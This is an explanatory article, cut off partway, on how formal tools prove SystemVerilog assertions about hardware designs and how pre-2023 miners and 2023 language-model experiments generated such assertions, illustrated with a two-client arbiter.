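# Using large language models to write formal properties for hardware designs

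## Circuits, assertions and the verdicts of a formal tool

Hardware verification is the work of checking, before a factory makes a chip, that its design behaves as the designers intended. Most of that work is simulation: engineers run a model of the circuit on chosen or random inputs and compare the outputs with what they expected. Simulation covers only the inputs that someone ran. Formal verification covers all of them. An engineer writes a precise statement about how the circuit's signals must behave over time, an assertion, and a tool tries to prove that the statement holds for every possible sequence of inputs, or to find a sequence that breaks it. Good assertions take time and scarce expertise to write, and since 2023 researchers have tried to have large language models write them. (Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT; they generate text, including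 code, in response to a written prompt.)

Errors that reach silicon are expensive because a faulty chip usually needs a respin, another round of manufacturing with new masks, the stencils that print the circuit. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at the design-software maker Siemens EDA, wrote in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that one set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars at the 3-nanometre generation. Foster also designs a long-running industry survey that the Wilson Research Group carries out. In its 2024 round, only 14 percent of chip projects had working silicon at the first attempt and 75 percent ran behind schedule, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same round,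 the average verification team peaked at more than 14 engineers, compared with about 12 designers, and that the designers spent about half their time on verification.

The 14 percent figure comes from 597 participants. The organisers recruited them from purchased industry lists and left out Siemens' own customer list, according to Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). The figure was 24 percent in the previous round and about 30 percent historically. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the organisers changed how they recruit participants in 2024. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) includes a warning about this change for anyone comparing with older rounds. The 2026 round kept the 2024 method, so the further drop from 14.4 to 5 percent, reported in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), is easier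 to trust. Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins, but firmware, power, clocking and timing contribute too, so better assertions would address only part of the problem.

### Registers, clock and state

Designers describe a digital circuit in source code at the register-transfer level, or RTL, usually in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. The code defines the circuit's registers, which are small memory cells, and specifies how each one changes at every tick of the clock, a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate. Between ticks, logic gates compute the registers' next values from their present values and the circuit's inputs. A state is one combination of values across all the registers. A reset input puts the registers into a defined starting state, and a state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from reset.

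Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) point out in *Bounded Model Checking* that the number of gates and registers in an n-bit counter grows roughly in proportion to n, but the counter has 2ⁿ states. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion states.

Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026), in *Large Lemma Miners*, print a circuit small enough to follow by hand. It is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between several clients, in this case two. The inputs `ir0` and `ir1` are the clients' requests and the outputs `ack0` and `ack1` are the grants. Two registers, `req0` and `req1`, hold copies of the requests, and a fifth register, `robin`, decides who goes first when both clients ask at once. With the branches grouped by case, the code comes to this:

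```
always @(posedge clk) begin
  req0 <= ir0;
  req1 <= ir1;
  if (rst)
    {ack0, ack1, robin} <= 3'b000;
  else case ({req0, req1})
    2'b00: {ack0, ack1} <= 2'b00;
    2'b10: {ack0, ack1} <= 2'b10;
    2'b01: {ack0, ack1} <= 2'b01;
    2'b11: if (!ack0 && !ack1) begin
             {ack0, ack1} <= {~robin, robin};
             robin        <= ~robin;
           end else
             {ack0, ack1} <= {~ack0, ~ack1};
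  endcase
end
```

The arrow `<=` assigns a value at the clock tick, and everything to its right uses the values from before the tick. When `ir0` goes high, the tick copies it into `req0`, but the `case` still uses the old `req0`, so the grant comes a tick later than a quick reading of the code suggests. Most of the problems described later come from this use of old values.

If only one client has a stored request, it gets the grant at the next tick. If both clients have stored requests and neither holds the grant, `robin` determines which one gets it (client 0 when `robin` is 0) and then flips, so the other client wins the next such tie. If both have stored requests while one holds the grant, the grant switches between them at every tick.

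The five registers have 32 possible states, of which 24 are reachable, all within two ticks of reset. In the other eight, `ack0` and `ack1` are both 1, and no line of the code can produce that pair. Three of the cases assign 00, 10 or 01. The pair `{~robin, robin}` always contains exactly one 1. The last assignment inverts a pair that is not 00, so the result cannot be 11.

### The notation

SystemVerilog Assertions, or SVA, is the part of SystemVerilog in which engineers write statements about signals over time. About 80 percent of the projects that use assertions at all use SVA, by the count that Zheng and colleagues cite. An SVA assertion names a clock edge, normally `@(posedge clk)`, and the tool evaluates it afresh in every clock cycle. A handful of operators do most of the work:

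- `a |-> b` is an implication within one cycle: whenever `a` holds, `b` must hold in that same cycle. The part before the arrow is the antecedent and the part after it the consequent.
- `a |=> b` moves the consequent one cycle on: whenever `a` holds, `b` must hold in the next cycle.
- `##n` is a delay of n cycles, so `a |-> ##1 b` and `a |=> b` mean the same.
- `$past(x)` is the value of `x` one cycle earlier. On the arbiter, `ack0 |-> $past(req0)` is true: client 0 never holds the grant unless its stored request stood in the previous cycle.
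- `disable iff (rst)` switches the check off while `rst` is high and abandons any check in progress.

The two arrows are easy to mix up. Peled and colleagues observed GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, describing `|->` as the next-cycle form and then reasoning from that mistake.

A statement in this notation can be used in three ways. With `assert`, the tool has to prove it. With `assume`, the tool takes it as given, which is how engineers describe the inputs that the rest of the chip can produce. With `cover`, the tool looks for a single run in which the event happens. Assumptions can turn a false assertion into a true one. On the arbiter, `ir0 |-> ##2 ack0` is false, because client 1 may hold the grant two cycles after client 0 requests it. If `assume property (!(ir0 && ir1))` is added to rule out simultaneous requests, the tool proves the assertion. The proof applies to the finished chip only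 if the two clients never make requests at the same time.

All the assertions above are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and a finite run is enough to show a violation. Liveness properties require that something good happens eventually, with no deadline. For example, `req0 |-> s_eventually ack0` states that every stored request of client 0 eventually gets a grant. To refute it, the tool needs an infinite run, which it presents as a finite path into a loop, as Biere and colleagues describe. The arbiter has such a run. Client 0 asks for a single cycle, at the same moment as client 1 and with `robin` at 1, so client 1 wins. By the next tick client 0's stored request has gone, and if neither client asks again, the circuit stays idle with `ack0` at 0 forever. Whether this is a bug depends on whether clients must hold their requests until served, which the RTL does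 not specify.

### Four assertions on the arbiter

The two opening lines below set the clock edge and the reset clause for everything that follows.

```
default clocking cb @(posedge clk); endclocking
default disable iff (rst);

never_both: assert property (!(ack0 && ack1));
ack_next:   assert property (ir0 |=> ack0);
ack_two:    assert property ((ir0 && !ir1) |-> ##2 ack0);
both_high:  assert property ((ack0 && ack1) |-> robin);
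```

The tool proves `never_both`. Reset sets both grants to 0, and no later tick can set both to 1, as the case-by-case reading of the code showed.

An engineer who knows that the arbiter answers a lone request promptly might write `ack_next`, and it is wrong. The tool refutes it with a run of two cycles. Suppose both requests are low during reset, and client 0 raises `ir0` in the first cycle afterwards:

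| cycle | ir0 | ir1 | req0 | req1 | ack0 | ack1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The antecedent holds in cycle 0, so the assertion requires `ack0` to be 1 in cycle 1. It is 0, because the tick at the end of cycle 0 only stored the request. A run like this, from reset to the violation, is a counterexample. It shows that the circuit and the assertion disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Here the assertion is wrong, since a designer may well choose to store requests before answering them. If the specification, the document that defines what the circuit should do, required a grant in the next cycle, the same counterexample would reveal a bug in the RTL.

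Cycle 2 of the table shows how to repair the assertion. `ack_two` gives the grant two cycles to arrive, and its antecedent also requires `ir1` to be low. If `ir0` is 1 and `ir1` is 0 in any cycle t, the stored requests are 1 and 0 in cycle t+1, whatever the arbiter was doing before. The `case` then takes the branch 10, and `ack0` is 1 in cycle t+2. The tool proves the assertion. With neither the reset clause nor an assumption that keeps `rst` low, a reset in cycle t+1 would clear `ack0` and refute the assertion.

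The tool also proves `both_high`, because the antecedent requires both grants at once, which never happens. For the same reason, it proves the opposite assertion, `(ack0 && ack1) |-> !robin`. A proof that succeeds only because the antecedent cannot occur is called vacuous. Engineers catch vacuous proofs with a companion cover property, here `cover property (ack0 && ack1)`. If the tool finds that no run reaches the antecedent, the proof carries no information about the consequent. Careless assumptions also produce vacuous proofs. Under `assume property (!ir0)`, the tool proves even the false `ack_next`, because its antecedent can no longer occur.

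### How a tool reaches its verdict

The two main commercial tools are Cadence's Jasper and Synopsys's VC Formal; SymbiYosys is a widely used open-source one. For a safety property, such a tool returns one of three verdicts: proven, falsified or bounded. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (Ding, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines these in terms of reachable states. Proven means that the assertion holds in every reachable state, for all time. Falsified means that the tool has found a trace from reset that violates the assertion. Bounded, which tools often label "undetermined", means that the tool found no violation within some number d of cycles from reset before it ran out of time. The assertion could still fail in cycle d+1. For example, if a counter starts at zero and adds one at each tick, an assertion that it never reaches 1,000,000 is false,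 but a tool that checks only the first 100 cycles will correctly report no violation up to that depth.

The tool derives all three verdicts from the same description of the circuit. It translates the RTL into two formulas, I(s) and T(s, s′). I(s) is true of exactly the states that reset can produce. T(s, s′) is true when one clock tick can lead from state s to state s′ under some input that the assumptions allow. The assertion becomes a condition P(s) on single states. If an assertion spans several cycles, the tool adds registers to keep the history. For `ack_next`, one extra bit m is enough. It stores the previous cycle's `ir0`, and P(s) is "if m is 1, `ack0` is 1".

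Bounded model checking looks for a violation within d ticks. It lays d+1 copies of the state side by side and asks whether values exist that make this formula true:

```
I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{d−1},s_d)
      ∧ ( ¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(s_d) )
```

The parts of the formula through the last tick condition restrict the states to a valid run from reset, and the part in brackets requires that run to violate the assertion at some point. A SAT solver then searches for 0s and 1s that satisfy this Boolean formula. If it finds them, they give the value of each signal in each cycle of a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, no violation occurs within d ticks of reset. For `ack_next`, the formula has no solution at d = 0 because m starts at 0. At d = 1, the solver returns the first two rows of the table above.

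In practice the tool starts at d = 0 and counts upwards. At each new depth it checks only the last state, because earlier rounds have cleared the others, and the solver reuses what it derived in those rounds, as *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) describes. The formula still grows with every cycle. On the solvers of 2003, Biere and colleagues put the practical limit at around 60 to 80 cycles for typical designs. One exception was the memory system of an Alpha processor, where engineers at Compaq compared bounded checking with an older method that stores whole sets of states as decision diagrams. For a bug 25 cycles deep, bounded checking took 85 seconds and the older method took 62,280. For a bug 144 cycles deep, the times were 10,820 and 44,550 seconds, so the advantage shrank from a factor of more than 700 to about four.

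Bounded checking can in principle give a full proof. If every reachable state lies within d ticks of reset, a search to depth d covers them all. The arbiter needs only two ticks, so a bounded check of `never_both` at depth 2 is a proof. A 32-bit counter that adds one per tick needs 4,294,967,295 ticks. For realistic circuits, even computing the required depth is hard. Biere and colleagues suggest using the length of the longest run from reset that never repeats a state, which a SAT solver can handle. This length overestimates the required depth, sometimes by a wide margin.

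Induction gets round the depth problem by dropping the walk from reset. It needs two checks:

```
base case:  I(s) ⇒ P(s)
step:       P(s) ∧ T(s,s′) ⇒ P(s′)
```

The base case checks that the assertion holds at reset. The inductive step checks that if the assertion holds in any state, reachable or not, it still holds one tick later. If both checks succeed, the assertion holds at reset and at every later tick, even though the solver never examines more than two states at a time. The assertion `never_both` passes both checks immediately.

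With `ack_two`, the step fails at first. The tool needs two history bits, m1 and m2, which record whether "`ir0` high and `ir1` low" held one cycle ago and two cycles ago, and P becomes "if m2 is 1, `ack0` is 1". The solver can start from a state in which m1 is 1 and `req0` is 0. No real run contains such a state, because the tick that sets m1 also stores the request, but the step formula does not exclude it. One tick later, m2 is 1 and `ack0` is 0, which violates P. Assuming P over two consecutive cycles and checking it in the third fixes this. The middle state must then follow from an actual tick, so m1 and `req0` agree and the step succeeds. The base case must now cover the first two cycles after reset. Engineers call this k-induction, where k is the number of consecutive cycles in which P is assumed.

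A failed induction step is therefore not evidence that an assertion is false, as Bradley (2013) notes in *Incremental, Inductive Model Checking*. Widening the window may not help, or may take too much computation, and for many true assertions the tool needs additional facts that rule out the impossible starting states.

IC3, an algorithm that its inventor, Bradley, dates to 2010 in *IC3 and beyond*, searches for those facts automatically. For example, Peled and colleagues attach the assertion `(req1 && ack0) |-> ##1 ack1` to the arbiter, which means that if client 1 is waiting while client 0 holds the grant, client 1 holds it in the next cycle. The assertion is true, but the step fails from states in which both stored requests and both grants are 1, because the last branch of the code then inverts the grants and `ack1` drops to 0. IC3 takes such a state and tries to show that the circuit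 cannot reach it. It starts with the state's negation, "at least one register differs from its value in this state", and removes registers for as long as the remaining statement still passes a base case and a step of its own. On the arbiter it can remove everything except the two grants, which leaves "`ack0` is 0 or `ack1` is 0", the same fact as `never_both`. With that fact added, the original assertion passes the step too.

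On larger circuits, a single fact seldom excludes a troublesome state permanently, so IC3 also uses facts that hold only for a limited number of ticks. Bradley explains in *Understanding IC3* that the method maintains a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, F₂, …, where F₀ contains the reset states and each Fᵢ contains at least every state that the circuit can reach within i ticks. If a new fact holds only for the first few sets, IC3 removes the states that violate it from those sets and later tries to extend the fact to further sets. When two neighbouring sets become equal, no tick leads out of them, and the assertion is proven. If IC3 finds a path from reset to a troublesome state, that path is a counterexample. IC3 solves many small SAT problems instead of one that grows with depth, so it uses relatively little memory and can run for a long time. Bradley concedes that bounded checking often finds bugs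 faster, but IC3 has found deep bugs in industrial designs that other formal methods missed. The methods complement each other, so engineers often run several at the same time and use the first answer.

### How much of the design a set of proofs touches

None of these algorithms can determine whether the engineer has written enough assertions, or the right ones. Biere and colleagues ask, "How can you know if what you wrote fully captures what you meant?" They conclude that no system is correct in itself; a tool can only compare it with a specification. Engineers can, however, measure how much of the design a set of assertions involves, using a few measures that differ in strictness.

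The broadest measure is the cone of influence, which is all the logic that can affect the signals in an assertion. For any assertion about `ack0`, the cone includes the whole arbiter, because `ack0` depends on both stored requests, both grants and `robin`.

A proof may use much less logic than its cone contains. The proof of `ack_two` needs the two request registers and the branch for 10, and nothing else in the `case`. The part a proof uses is its proof core, and formal core coverage is the share of the design's logic that falls within the cores of a set of proofs. Jasper can list the RTL statements outside the cores, and *MicroAssert* (2026), a system that generates assertions for processors, feeds that list into its next round of generation. On the arbiter, the proofs of `never_both` and `ack_two` leave the line `robin <= ~robin` outside their cores. If an engineer deleted that line, client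 0 would win every tie, but both assertions would still hold.

Mutation coverage makes that kind of experiment systematic. A program injects small faults into the RTL, one at a time, and measures the share that make at least one assertion fail. The faults typically alter an operator, a condition or an assignment, as in *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (2026), where each undetected fault becomes a target for a new assertion. If a fault in the arbiter's last branch changes `{~ack0, ~ack1}` to `{~ack0, ack1}`, a run in which client 1 holds the grant while both clients wait ends with both grants high, and `never_both` fails. If a fault instead replaces `{~robin, robin}` with `{robin, ~robin}`, the wrong client wins each tie, but the two bits still differ, so both assertions hold and the fault goes undetected. This happens even though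 the original expression counts towards formal core coverage, because the proof of `never_both` relies on its two bits being different. Only an assertion about which client should win a tie would catch the fault.

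## Before 2023: assertions from experts, templates and simulation traces

An engineer can write assertions for a five-register arbiter directly from its code. On larger circuits, a formal verification tool often cannot prove the obvious formulation of an assertion, and part of an expert's skill is finding one that it can. Darbari and Singleton (2016), two engineers at the chip designer Imagination Technologies, describe their methods in *Industrial Strength Formal Using Abstractions*.

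### What experts could prove

One of their circuits is an arbiter that takes requests from four clients and passes them to four outputs, with at most one grant per cycle. If two clients request the same output, the earlier request goes first. If both requests arrive in the same cycle, the one from the lower-numbered client goes first.

Darbari and Singleton check all of this with a single assertion and bookkeeping code alongside the design. The code includes a signal, `watched_req`, that holds the number of one client. Nothing drives this signal, so the tool can give it any value, and an assumption keeps that value constant during a run. One proof therefore covers every client. A second undriven signal lets the tool choose which of that client's requests to follow.

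A counter then keeps the watched client's place in the queue. It goes up with each accepted request and down with each grant. In the cycle that accepts the watched request, it adds only the requests with equal or higher priority, and from then on it can only fall. When it stands at 1, the next grant must go to the watched client:

```
assert property (sampled_in && hsk_out_glbl && (tracking_counter == 1)
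                 |=> sampled_out);
```

Here `sampled_in` records that the watched request has arrived, `hsk_out_glbl` marks a grant in the current cycle, and `sampled_out` records that the watched client has received its grant. Suppose the arbiter has accepted a request from client 3, and one cycle later accepts requests from clients 0, 1 and 2, all for the same output. If client 1 is the watched client, the counter goes from 1 to 3, because clients 0 and 1 count but client 2 ranks behind client 1 and does not. The grants to clients 3 and 0 bring it back to 1. If the arbiter grants client 2 next, the assertion fails.

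Darbari and Singleton tried the method on priority, first-come-first-served and round-robin arbiters. The tool finished the proofs within seconds for up to 4 to 8 clients and within minutes for up to 128, and it found bugs in some of the designs. Because the counter encodes who should win a tie, an assertion of this kind can catch a swapped tie rule, which `never_both` and `ack_two` miss. The assertion as printed seems to miss deadlock, though Darbari and Singleton list deadlock among the faults it catches. The assertion's antecedent requires a grant, so an arbiter that stopped granting altogether would pass. For queues, Darbari and Singleton add a separate liveness assertion that whatever goes in eventually comes out.

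Even a well-formulated assertion could be too hard for a tool to prove. To check that a queue returns data in the right order, Darbari and Singleton watch one data word and count the words ahead of it. With this alone, the tool ran out of capacity after 24 hours on a queue with 16 places. They then added four helper assertions, extra statements that rule out impossible states. One gives the watched word's exact position in the queue's memory, calculated from the counter and the queue's read pointer. The tool proved the easier helpers first and assumed them when proving the harder ones. With the helpers, it verified a queue with 8,192 places in 518 seconds. An engineer has to know how this particular queue stores its data to write such helpers.

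Darbari and Singleton also verified a memory arbiter with nine clients and eight memory banks. A single model of all its rules would have been too complex for the tool to handle, so they split the behaviour into scenarios. They generated 64 assertions about the order of requests, which took up to an hour to prove, and 176 about priority, which took five to seven minutes. The 176 cover two groups of four clients, eight banks and the eleven ways in which two or more clients in a group can collide. Each assertion had a cover property to expose a vacuous proof. The proofs revealed no new bugs, because the team had already simulated the design extensively, but they established that the arbitration rules held in every case.

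### Rules mined from simulation traces

Assertion miners try to do without the expert. They record how a circuit behaves in simulation and look for rules that the recording never breaks. The best-known miner is GoldMine, from the University of Illinois. Shobha Vasudevan's group presented it at the DATE conferences of 2010 and 2011, according to Grainger College of Engineering's *Error-free hardware?* (2011). Sheridan, Liu and Vasudevan, in *GoldMine*, describe the procedure:

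1. GoldMine simulates the circuit on random inputs, usually for 10,000 cycles, and records the signals.
2. For each output, it works out the cone of influence, so that it does not mistake a chance correlation with an unrelated signal for a rule.
3. It grows a decision tree. At each node it splits the recorded samples on the signal that best predicts the output, and it stops when all samples in a branch agree. Each such branch becomes a candidate assertion.
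4. A formal tool checks the candidates against the RTL and discards the false ones.
5. Each counterexample joins the recorded samples, and the tree splits further.

On the two-client arbiter, suppose the simulation contains only one tie from idle, which client 0 wins, after which both clients keep requesting for a while. A tree for the next value of `ack0` could end in four branches:

```
!req0                    |=> !ack0
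req0 && !req1            |=>  ack0
req0 &&  req1 &&  ack0   |=> !ack0
req0 &&  req1 && !ack0   |=>  ack0
```

The tool proves the first three. It refutes the fourth with a run that contains a second tie from idle, when `robin` is 1 and client 1 wins. Once that run is added to the samples, the last branch no longer has a uniform outcome, so GoldMine splits it on `ack1` and `robin`. One of the new branches is `(req0 && req1 && !ack0 && !ack1 && robin) |=> !ack0`, which is true. The refinement works even without simulation data, starting from the candidate "the output is always 0".

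Every candidate follows a fixed template in which the values of some Boolean signals in successive cycles imply the value of another. The template cannot express arithmetic or "eventually", so GoldMine could not have produced the expert's assertion with its counter.

Sheridan and colleagues applied GoldMine to three modules of Rigel, a processor design with more than 1,000 cores. It found true assertions for 88 percent of the outputs in the writeback stage, but for only 47 percent in the decode stage and 36 percent in the fetch stage, where behaviour depends on earlier cycles. Rigel's designers then graded a sample of the assertions. They considered 18 percent trivial and would have written 63 percent themselves. Another 18 percent described complex relationships that no designer would have written, some spanning more than six levels of logic. Only 2 percent captured what the designers called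 subtle design intent.

*HARM* (Germiniani and Pravadelli, 2022) lets the engineer guide the search with three kinds of hint: templates with gaps, the expressions that may fill them, and formulas for ranking the results. It fills the gaps, using a decision tree to build antecedents where the template specifies one, and keeps the assertions that hold throughout the trace. For example, an engineer interested in simultaneous requests could fix `req0 && req1` in the antecedent and let HARM fill in the rest. HARM does not need the RTL and does not run a formal tool, so its assertions are only "likely" and may fail on inputs outside the trace.

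On each of five small test designs, HARM's assertions caught at least as many injected faults as GoldMine's. On a million-cycle trace from one arbiter, HARM finished in 34 seconds, while GoldMine took more than five hours. The hints also helped to find trojans, or malicious circuitry, hidden in three encryption circuits. Germiniani and Pravadelli set HARM to favour rare and complicated behaviour, and assertions that described the trojan ranked first for all three circuits.

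Hints also have drawbacks. *Automatic Assertion Mining in Assertion-Based Verification* (Heidari Iman, Di Natale and Morin-Allory, 2026) reports that HARM cannot discover anything outside its templates. In the paper's experiments, HARM also generated far more assertions than other miners but did not necessarily cover more of the design's behaviour.

A deeper problem is that a mined rule describes what the circuit does, whether or not the designers wanted it. Take the arbiter with the tie rule swapped, so that `{robin, ~robin}` replaces `{~robin, robin}`. A miner that simulates this faulty version will find that client 1 wins a tie from idle when `robin` is 0:

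```
(req0 && req1 && !ack0 && !ack1 && !robin) |=> ack1
```

The formal tool proves the assertion because it is true of the faulty RTL. If an engineer later repairs the arbiter, the assertion fails, and the repair looks like a bug. A formal filter removes rules that held in simulation only by chance, but it keeps rules that the circuit follows and should not. Sheridan and colleagues concede that GoldMine may miss bugs where the design departs from its specification. They recommend it mainly for regression testing, in which engineers mine assertions from one version of a design and check later versions against them to catch unintended changes.

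The difficulty is smaller if the trace comes from a source that engineers already trust. *RTLuminate* (2026), a system for generating RTL with language models, uses HARM on reference traces from a testbench, so the mined rules describe expected behaviour. This requires a reference, and the rules still cover only what the testbench exercised. Mined assertions have also been used to test language models. *AssertionBench*, by Pulavarthi, Nandal and colleagues, uses assertions from GoldMine and HARM as reference answers.

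### Annotations on a module's interface

*AutoSVA* (Orenes-Vera, Manocha and colleagues, 2021) avoids the miners' problem by taking the expected behaviour from a general pattern. Many hardware modules receive requests and send responses. In any such module, every request should eventually get a response, and every response should belong to a request. The designer marks in comments on the module's interface which signals form a request, which form the response, and which carry details such as an identification number. AutoSVA turns these comments into assertions, assumptions and the bookkeeping code they need.

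On the arbiter, annotations could name `ir0` as a request, `ack0` as its acknowledgement, and `ir0` again as a signal that must stay stable until then. AutoSVA's rules for these attributes lead to two statements of this form:

```
assume property ((ir0 && !ack0) |=> $stable(ir0));
assert property (ir0 |-> s_eventually ack0);
```

Without the assumption, the assertion is false, because a client that holds its request for only one cycle may lose a tie and never get a grant. The assumption makes the assertion true by requiring the client to hold its request until it is served. For requests that a module sends out, AutoSVA instead assumes that the rest of the chip eventually responds and asserts that the module holds its request steady.

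Orenes-Vera and colleagues tested AutoSVA on seven modules from two open-source projects, the Ariane processor core and the OpenPiton many-core design. It generated 236 properties from 110 lines of annotation. One property exposed a bug in Ariane's memory management unit, which translates the addresses programs use. When given a misaligned address, the unit reported an error at once but also started a lookup it should have skipped. If the lookup also failed, the unit sent a second response to the same request. The formal tool found the bug in less than a second, with a five-cycle trace, and proved the assertion after the repair. In OpenPiton, three lines of annotation led to the discovery of a deadlock in a buffer.

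Some counterexamples were false alarms. In one, a stream of requests for data addresses kept the lookup unit busy forever, so it never handled a request for an instruction address. One instruction cannot cause that many data lookups in practice, so Orenes-Vera and colleagues added an assumption to exclude the case. For one of OpenPiton's caches, several counterexamples remained because the annotations did not restrict the incoming messages enough.

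AutoSVA does not check most of what a module computes. It can check that data passes through unchanged, but its request-and-response assertions would all hold for an adder that answered every request promptly with the wrong sum. In *Using LLMs to Facilitate Formal Verification of RTL*, Orenes-Vera, Martonosi and Wentzlaff (2023) later used GPT-4 to write safety assertions in addition to those AutoSVA generates.

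### Translating single sentences

Another line of work started from the specification. Zhao and Harris (*Automatic Assertion Generation from Natural Language Specifications Using Subtree Analysis*) parsed each sentence into a grammatical tree and matched parts of the tree to parts of an assertion. They did not use the RTL, so its bugs cannot carry over into the assertions. Hand-written grammar rules handle varied wording poorly, so Keszöcze and Harris (*Chatbot-Based Assertion Generation from Natural Language Specifications*, 2019) trained Google's chatbot framework Dialogflow to accept a wider range of phrasing.

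*SpecToSVA* (Parthasarathy, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial system that Synopsys built. A classifier first picks out the sentences worth translating, and neural networks trained on parsed sentences then produce the SVA. For instance, the system produces `$fell(ireq) |-> iack` from a sentence that lets `IREQ` fall only while `IACK` is high. Engineers judged the translations correct for 49 to 74 percent of the sentences, depending on the documents. These percentages include incomplete assertions, in which SpecToSVA inserted a placeholder for the engineer to fill in because the sentence did not give the length of a delay or the exact condition for an empty buffer.

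Aditi and Hsiao fine-tuned CodeT5 and PLBART, two language models for program code that are much smaller than GPT-4, by training them further on English sentences paired with assertions. According to Zheng and colleagues, the system checks each assertion it produces by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original sentence. A large difference suggests an error in one of the translations.

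This check can miss two kinds of error. If the model confuses `|->` with `|=>` in both directions, the errors cancel and the result matches the original sentence. A correct translation may also describe behavior the circuit does not have. "If client 0 makes a request, it holds the grant in the next cycle" translates correctly into `ack_next` and back, but the arbiter violates that assertion. Running a formal tool on RTL would have revealed the mismatch, but Aditi and Hsiao did not do this.

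All these translators also need a single sentence that contains the whole property. Parthasarathy and colleagues name this as SpecToSVA's main limitation, because the information for one assertion may be spread over a document of more than 1,000 pages. An arbiter's specification might state in its introduction that access is fair and describe the `robin` register in a table much later. To write an assertion about ties from these passages, someone has to connect them and realise that a tie from idle is the case to test. None of the tools built before large language models could combine passages in this way to work out what should be checked.

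## 2023: prompting GPT-4 for assertions, from a queue to a processor core

Earlier translators relied on hand-written grammars or on training with pairs of sentences and assertions. In 2023, researchers tested whether general-purpose language models could write assertions from a prompt alone. Two groups gave the model a sentence describing the property, while a third gave it only the circuit's source code and left it to choose what to check.

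### One sentence per assertion

Kande, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-assisted Generation of Hardware Assertions*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model for program code, on security assertions. Two of their ten circuits were toy designs. The other eight came from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and from the hardware security competition Hack@DAC, trimmed to fewer than 100 lines each. Every circuit had a reference assertion. One of the toy designs is a register that must not change while it is locked, and its reference amounts to this:

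```
assert property (@(posedge clk) $past(lock) |-> (data == $past(data)));
```

Each prompt described the property in a comment, at one of three levels of detail. For the locked register, the shortest comment requires only that the register stay the same if locked. The middle one uses the real signal names, and the longest also gives the clock edge and the cycle each value comes from. The researchers also varied the example assertion in the prompt, the opening words of the answer, the model's settings and the source code, which was correct, faulty or missing. That made 2,268 prompts per circuit. Codex answered each ten times, for 226,800 assertions in all.

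To score an assertion, a simulator ran through all combinations of the signals' values. The assertion counted as correct if it failed on exactly the same inputs as the reference. This comparison doesn't use the circuit, so the experiment measures translation, not whether an assertion holds on a design.

Of the assertions Codex generated, 36 percent compiled. Of those that compiled and ran to the end, 26.54 percent were correct, or about 9 percent of all the assertions generated. Nearly half of the correct ones were for a single circuit, a bus access controller. The paper's first version, with 75,600 assertions, had a success rate of about 4.53 percent, which is the figure *LAAG-RV* (2024) cites.

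Detail in the prompt made the largest difference. With the longest comment and a closely matching example, 72.16 percent of the assertions that ran were correct. This fell to 24.62 percent with the middle comment and a simpler example, and to around 5 percent without any example. The best prompt reached 93.55 percent, while 595 of the 2,268 prompts stayed below 5 percent. Replacing "assert that" with "property to check that" made little difference.

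The 93.55 percent is less impressive than it looks. For the locked register, the longest comment is the reference assertion in words, and the matching example is nearly the same assertion with other signals:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) ($past(w_en) == 0) |-> (r_en == $past(r_en)));
```

An engineer who can write that prompt can probably write the assertion. Kande and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires some security expertise.

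One of Codex's wrong answers for the register was `lock |-> (data == $past(data))`, which lacks `$past` around `lock`. This assertion can fail in the cycle when `lock` rises, because the register was still open at the previous tick and `data` may have just changed. Another answer required `data == data`, which is true of every circuit. A formal tool would prove it, so counting proofs would treat it as a success, but the comparison with a reference rejects it.

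Researchers at Stanford presented nl2sva, a system that keeps an engineer in the process, at the DAV '23 workshop in July 2023. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, GPT-4 takes the circuit and the engineer's sentence and returns an assertion and separate translations of the sentence's parts. The engineer reviews these, Jasper checks the assertion, and the results feed into the next attempt.

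The part-by-part translations come from an earlier tool of the same group, nl2spec, which produces formulas in temporal logic, the mathematical notation on which SVA is based. Caroline Trippel, one of its developers, gives the example "a holds until b holds or always a holds" on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. The "or" could join two complete statements or belong to what follows "until". With nl2spec, the user can resolve this by adding brackets to one part instead of rewriting the whole formula. Of 36 difficult sentences from experts, nl2spec translated 21 correctly on its own and 31 with a user's corrections, while an earlier method translated two correctly.

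No such figures exist for nl2sva, which its developers demonstrated on two toy circuits. Someone must also have identified the requirement before using the tool, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

### Rules for a queue

In September 2023, Orenes-Vera and colleagues presented AutoSVA2, an extension of AutoSVA that gives GPT-4 the RTL and a list of general rules for writing SVA, but no description of what the circuit is for. They left out the description because open-source and academic hardware often lacks a precise specification, and designers settle many details only when they write the RTL.

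They developed the rules on a small queue, or FIFO (first in, first out). In each round, GPT-4 wrote a set of assertions, Jasper checked them, and an engineer studied the failures and added or reworded a rule. Every round started in a fresh chat, so earlier mistakes could not affect the next answer. The method works best on RTL that the engineer trusts, because every counterexample then points to a faulty assertion. A selection of the rounds shows how the errors changed:

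| round | assertions | failed | main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | did not compile | internal signal without the module's name |
| 3 | 8 | did not compile | `foreach` loop around assertions |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | same-cycle arrow where the next-cycle arrow belongs |
| 12 | 10 | 7 | too many uses of `$past` |
| 14 | 12 | 4 | counter without wrap-around, wrong signal |
| 22 | 9 | 1 | `$past` in the antecedent |
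| 23 | 8 | 0 | none, all proven |

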